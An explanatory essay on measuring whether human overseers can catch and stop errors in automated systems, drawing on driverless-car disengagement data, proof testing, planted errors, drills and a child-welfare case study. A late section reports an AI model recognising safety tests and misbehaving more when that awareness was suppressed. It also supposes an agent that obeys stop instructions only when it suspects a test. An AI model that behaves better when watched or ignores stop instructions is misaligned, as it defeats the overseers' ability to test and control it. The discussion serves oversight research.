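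*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that city streets are harder than motorways, but that the reports don't record what types of road make up the mileage. It adds that some companies leave out takeovers they consider unnecessary. Robohub notes that companies typically tell safety drivers to take over if they have any doubt, but that drivers and companies differ in what they count as doubt. Each company's figure therefore depends on its drivers' threshold for taking over (their "criterion" in signal detection) as well as on its software.

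The reports also exclude testing in other states and all driving under deployment permits, which allow a commercial service. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, so readers can infer little about most of its driving from its 174 disengagements.

Comparing a company with itself over time removes only some of these differences. Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its software may have got worse, or the company may have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful.

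*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) identifies four problems with using compliance data to compare systems. The recorded event may not measure the ability in question, and the systems may have had different opportunities to fail, worked in different conditions or recorded events differently. All four could affect a comparison of benefit offices. A hold may not be a caught error, one office may handle more claims than another or harder ones, and a log may omit holds that a manager cancelled.

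California dropped disengagement reporting in new rules adopted on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that this reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and that the old rule had included precautionary and routine takeovers. Companies must now report collisions, hard braking, stranded driverless cars, miles driven and certain system failures. In tests with a safety driver, they must report a system failure only if the driver takes over in response. A failure the driver misses will appear in the data only if it leads to something else on the list, such as a collision. Hard braking is a useful addition because it can reveal a problem even if the driver missed it.

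### Making the rate informative

An override rate is much more informative if the office knows how often the software is wrong. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who overrides none of 10,000 decisions has probably missed about ten errors. After only 500 decisions, the office could conclude little from the lack of overrides, because there would be a 61% chance that the software had made no errors.

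To find the errors that reviewers missed, someone has to recheck decisions they let stand. Suppose an auditor rechecks a random sample of 200 such decisions for each of the two reviewers with nine overrides. The auditor should find about ten errors for the reviewer who missed 491, and almost certainly none for the one who missed a single error. But finding no errors wouldn't prove that a reviewer catches nine errors in ten. If a reviewer had missed 50 errors among the 10,000 decisions, the auditor would still find none more than a third of the time.

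The EDPS defines effective oversight by its "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which also favours checking results over counting interventions. Outcome data also need careful handling. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes how its researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant crash reports before comparing driverless cars with human drivers. Driverless-car companies are also more likely than ordinary drivers to report every qualifying crash.

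Comparing reviewers can help even if nobody knows the error rate. Suppose Mara and Jonas worked in the same office and each reviewed 10,000 randomly assigned claims. Mara holds 50, and a recheck finds that the original decision was wrong in 45 of them. Jonas holds five, and the original decision was wrong in four. Both should have received about the same number of errors, so Mara probably catches roughly 11 times as many as Jonas.

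If two reviewers check the same claims separately, the office can also estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first catches 40 errors, the second catches 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%. If the second reviewer also caught 60% of all the errors, there were 50 in total. The two reviewers found 46 different errors, so both missed four. The real number is probably higher, because errors that are easy for one person to spot tend to be easy for the other.

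A change in the override rate over time is mainly a reason to investigate. If overrides halve after a software update, the update may have removed errors or made them harder to see. Rechecking a sample of decisions from before and after the update can show which is more likely.

### Why a target would backfire

A manager who worries that reviewers approve everything might require them to override at least 2% of decisions. If the software makes ten errors in 10,000 decisions, reviewers would have to make 200 overrides, and at least 190 of those would be wrong. The easiest way to meet the target would be to hold claims where a delay causes no trouble, but those may not be the claims most likely to contain errors. The target would also penalise an office whose developers had already changed the software to stop it making the decisions reviewers would have overridden.

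A target for fewer overrides can make testing more dangerous. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that treating disengagements per mile as a measure of safety encourages companies to improve the number instead of safety. A company could lower the number by choosing easier roads, or by having its safety drivers wait longer before they take over, which would raise the risk of a crash.

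Either kind of target also makes the rate less informative. If every reviewer overrides exactly 2% of decisions, an auditor can no longer use differences in their rates to decide whose files to check first. An office that wants targets could instead set one for the share of errors caught and another for the share of correct decisions wrongly held, both measured on rechecked files. A reviewer couldn't improve both figures just by becoming more or less suspicious.

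## What evidence could establish a capacity that has never been used?

An auditor can recheck files to find out how many errors Mara missed, but only if the software made some. If it made no serious mistakes for a year, the auditor could not learn from that year's files what she would have done about one. Glassmakers have a similar problem in judging how fragile an unbroken glass is, but they can break a few from a production line and draw conclusions about the rest, because the glasses are nearly identical. Engineers can likewise learn about an override button from how nearly identical ones have failed. Operators differ much more from one another, and testing an operator may change how she behaves.

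### Testing the equipment

A proof test is a periodic check for hidden faults in a safety device. Some faults are obvious at once because they set off an alarm or stop the plant. Others leave the device looking normal but unable to act, and nobody finds out until someone tests it or needs it.

Engineers summarise this danger as the average probability of failure on demand. If hidden failures happen at a constant rate λ, and someone tests the device at intervals of τ and repairs any fault, then:

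average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ / 2

Just after a test, the chance that the device is dead is about zero. It rises to about λτ, the failure rate times the test interval, just before the next test, so the average is about half of λτ. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the example of a component that has two hidden failures per million hours and is tested once a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so λτ is about 1.75% and the average is about 0.9%. Such a component is dead without anyone knowing for an average of 77 hours a year.

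If a component fails at a constant rate λ and nobody ever tests it, the chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). At a rate of about 1.8% a year, that chance is about 30% after 20 years, even though its record contains no failures.

Testing a single component can't confirm the failure rate, because about 56 yearly tests will pass, on average, before one finds a fault. But Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a site with 25 such components should find a failed one roughly every second year. Engineers therefore pool results from many similar devices.

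The formula assumes that the test would reveal any fault. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, shows the effect of a test that misses some. In the example, a valve that must close in an emergency develops 0.016 hidden faults a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test only every four years. The valve's average probability of failure is 3.2%. Moving it part of the way every three months would reveal just over half of the faults and reduce the average to 1.5%. But even if staff did this every hour, the average would never fall below 1.4%, because the remaining faults would still go undetected until the next full test.

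Pressing Mara's hold button every morning without checking whether the letter stayed in the building would be a partial test of the same kind. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* lists reasons tests leave such gaps. Some parts, such as canisters of powder that suppress explosions, can't be tested without destroying them, and some tests would expose workers to other dangers.

Spare equipment protects less when a single fault can disable all of it. Suppose a shutdown system has three identical sensors and needs any two of them to work. Each sensor develops an average of one hidden fault per million hours, and staff test all three once a year. If 10% of faults disable all three sensors at once, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that these shared faults account for about 87% of the system's chance of failing. For the same reason, a second hold button would add little protection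 if it used the same server as the first.

### How much a clean record proves

An office can also run drills, but a perfect score doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 30 drills without a failure, that upper limit is roughly 10%. An operator who fails one time in ten would have about a 4% chance of passing all 30.

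*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the same rule for trials in which nobody suffered a suspected side effect. It also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied for how long. Mara's empty log is like a trial with no patients. Her software made no serious mistakes, so she was never tested, and the rule sets no limit on how often she would fail.

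To show that an operator fails less than 1% of the time, an office would need about 300 clean drills, or nearly six years of weekly ones. It could reach 300 sooner by pooling drills from many operators, but the result would then describe their average failure rate. Suppose ten operators each pass three drills. Together they have 30 clean results, but each operator has only three, which is compatible with failing more than 60% of the time.

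The drills must also be independent and varied. Thirty planted income records would provide almost no evidence of what Mara would do in a server failure.

Under HSE's industrial safety guidance, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant must meet the stricter standard for automatic safety systems if it claims that an alarm and the operator's response to it reduce the risk of a major accident by a factor of more than ten. A tenfold reduction means failing at most one time in ten, which is about what 30 drills of the whole response without a failure could support. The guidance deliberately doesn't set a reliability figure for the operator, so a plant still has to justify its own.

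### Planted errors

Seeded errors, which are known faults planted among real cases, directly measure the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Anthropic, for example, planted a dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. A benefit office could plant a fictitious claim with a stranger's income record attached, provided it could reliably remove the claim before a letter went out.

For years, airports have planted errors by using software to add an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The software then shows the security officer whether they caught it. Officers at one European airport caught 88% of these images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Earlier studies had found rates of about 80% to 90%.

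But some of the planted images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 of them, and 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a weapon where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images where the software had added the weapon to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. The researchers think the system still serves its purpose, since two-thirds of the images looked realistic. Even so, officers may catch some planted weapons by spotting the flaws, which would make the 88% an overestimate.

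Planting errors also changes the performance it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays, all with a T, into 250 ordinary ones and told students after each extra display that it had contained a T. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms.

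An office that keeps planting errors therefore gains a safeguard as well as a test. But one that stops after a month can't assume that its reviewers will keep catching as many errors. The benefit is also narrow. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the extra displays helped mainly with whichever letter appeared in them more often. Eye tracking suggested that students were looking more at shapes resembling the planted letter, rather than searching more of the display. If Mara's office planted only strangers' income records, she might become very good at finding those but no better at noticing a mistyped rule.

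### Why drills mislead

People often know that a drill is coming. In the United States, airport security staff face covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a prohibited item through a checkpoint. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, found that screeners at 40 airports did worse when a contractor hired by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) repeated such tests than when local TSA staff ran them. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap later narrowed, which the TSA attributed to better communication with local managers about the results.

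In 2017, inspectors from the Department of Homeland Security covertly tested airport checkpoints. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reports that a source told ABC News a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". The exact results are classified, but the public summary by the department's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2017) confirms weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures. The 80% figure isn't comparable to the 88% success rate in Europe, because a checkpoint can fail a covert test at any stage, while a planted image tests only whether an officer notices a weapon on a screen. Passengers depend on the whole checkpoint, so a covert test is closer to what they need to know.

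Drills are also usually milder than emergencies. They tend to involve one fault at a time, on a day when enough staff are present. By drilling with a single stalled taxi, Waymo would have learned nothing about the queue of requests that built up when San Francisco lost power. Simulators can combine several faults and introduce them without warning, as in the test of airline pilots with false airspeed readings, but they don't make people fear for their lives.

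Finally, a drill can restore the skill it is supposed to measure. If Mara has held nothing for a year, her first surprise drill shows how well she performs after a year, but a second drill a week later shows only how well she performs after a week. An office that wants to know how long gaps affect performance should therefore pay most attention to first attempts, and could give different operators their first drill after gaps of different lengths.

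All three problems usually make people look better than they are, so a failed drill is more informative than a passed one. An operator who misses a mild fault that she half expects would probably also miss one in a real emergency.

### An accidental experiment in Pennsylvania

Sometimes a system goes wrong by itself in a way that researchers can measure afterwards. This happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that scored each case from 1 to 20. If the software predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

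The county later discovered that the software had been getting some information wrong, often because a database returned zeros, so some cases had received the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and compared them with what staff had done.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases the software had marked as mandatory, and 57% of the cases it had wrongly marked. They were less likely to follow the software when it was wrong, even though disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. They still followed it in most of those cases.

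Hotline staff did much better when the score was too low. Among cases that the software had scored between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underscored families, but for only 15% of the others. This suggests that hotline staff had noticed real problems that the score did not reflect.

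This evidence has a great advantage over a drill, because staff were handling real reports about children and did not know that anyone would study their response. But an "error" here means a difference from the score the software should have given, which was only a prediction. A family with a wrongly high score might still have needed a visit, so some of the 57% may have been good decisions. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones.

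The result may depend on conditions that other offices lack. Staff heard the caller's account and could look up the original records, which were often correct when the software's information wasn't. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. If Mara's screen had shown only the software's version of a family's income, she couldn't have used her skill at comparing records.

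No office should create such a fault on purpose, but many have had one. After any software error, an office can check which decisions the error affected and how staff handled them, including the errors they let through.

### Testing authority and willingness

Drills rarely test whether an organisation will accept an override. In a drill, everyone knows that stopping the machine is the right answer, and nobody loses money or misses a deadline because of it. Mara might pass every drill and still hesitate to hold 300 real letters on a Friday afternoon.

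One way to test an unused override is to use it when little is at stake. Herrmann describes a plant operator who ignores an AI system's advice to replace a pump, while keeping a spare ready, to learn how reliable the advice is. Mara could similarly hold a few doubtful refusals for a day. If her manager released them without asking why, the office would learn that her decision to hold a case may not be respected, which her job description wouldn't show. Her manager might act differently in a larger dispute, but would be unlikely to accept a week's delay after rejecting a delay of one day.

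An auditor can also look for working conditions that would undermine an operator. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight (causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions), and each can fail for reasons that are visible without an emergency. An operator with only a few seconds to respond may know too little about the situation or, in extreme cases, have no time to press the button. Supervising a fleet of driverless cars may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, which Sterz and colleagues count as a lack of self-control. An operator with two roles may have conflicting intentions. A recruiter, for example, may have to prevent unfair rejections and also invite only the candidates who look best.

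*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects these conditions to research on what makes a job satisfying. It suggests that people are more likely to want to do the job properly when the work is interesting and gives them some autonomy and a sense of contributing, although good design can't rule out people with bad intentions.

This kind of evidence is easy to gather, but it can only rule out a capacity, not establish one. If we found that Jonas has ten seconds for each claim, we could conclude that he can't assess them. Finding that he has ten minutes, good training and a supportive manager would show only that he faces no obvious obstacle.

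### AI agents that recognise a test

An AI agent, like its operator, may behave differently in a drill. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it seemed to be undergoing a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

The rule of three can fail for any override that relies on the agent's cooperation, such as a message telling it to stop, because the rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose an agent always stops when it recognises a test, but ignores one instruction in five when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will fail only 2% of them and have about a 55% chance of passing 30 in a row. After 30 passes, the rule would suggest a failure rate of at most 10%, when the true rate in real use is 20%.

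More realistic tests help. For example, users can interrupt an agent at random during ordinary work, when there is nothing artificial for it to notice. But these interruptions show only that the agent stops when stopping is routine, and it might not stop if that kept it from finishing a task it had strong reasons to complete.

A safer approach is to build an override that doesn't need the agent to cooperate, such as one that cuts off the agent's access to files and networks from outside. Engineers can then test the override on a simple program they have written to keep going as long as it can. This is much closer to proof testing a valve. The test wouldn't show that the operator would notice a problem in time, and an agent might still find a route the engineers had missed.

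### Putting the parts together

An office with evidence about each part still has to combine it. Suppose tests suggest the following figures for a serious fault in the claims software:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| The override works | 0.99 |
| The operator notices the fault | 0.6 |
| She knows what to do and does it in time | 0.8 |
| She has the authority and is willing to act | 0.9 |

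The chance that she stops the fault is 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.43. A safety case that relied on the 0.99 alone would be badly wrong. Because she fails about 57% of the time, she reduces the risk by a factor of less than two. To reduce it by a factor of ten, each of the four steps would have to succeed more than 97% of the time.

The calculation also shows that money is better spent on alerts than on the button. Alerts that helped her notice 80% of faults instead of 60% would raise the total to 57%, while a button that worked 99.9% of the time would raise it by less than half a percentage point.

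Each figure must come from cases that got past the earlier steps. If a trainer starts a drill by telling Mara that something is wrong, the drill can measure what she does next, but it may include faults she would never have noticed herself, and those may also be the hardest to deal with. Similarly, 0.99 is the wrong figure for the button if the fault is a server failure that disables the button.

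The total can be no more certain than its least certain figure. If 0.6 means that she caught 18 of 30 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be from about 41% to 77%. The total could then be from 29% to 55%, even if the other three figures were exact. Drills that run from the first sign of trouble to the held letter avoid the multiplication, but an office needs the separate figures to find out why a drill failed.

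Whether 43% is enough depends on what else protects people. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so an operator counts as effective if they are effective enough for the situation. They read Article 14 of the AI Act as setting a minimum level, but the article gives no figure and prescribes no drills. European aviation rules require officers at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening if they catch too few planted images. A similar rule for high-risk AI systems would require somebody to check that people are able to intervene.

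Any such check would have to be repeated. A software update can introduce faults unlike the planted ones, and a new manager can withdraw authority the old one gave. If Jonas replaces Mara, the figure for the button may still be valid, but the office has to measure the other three again.
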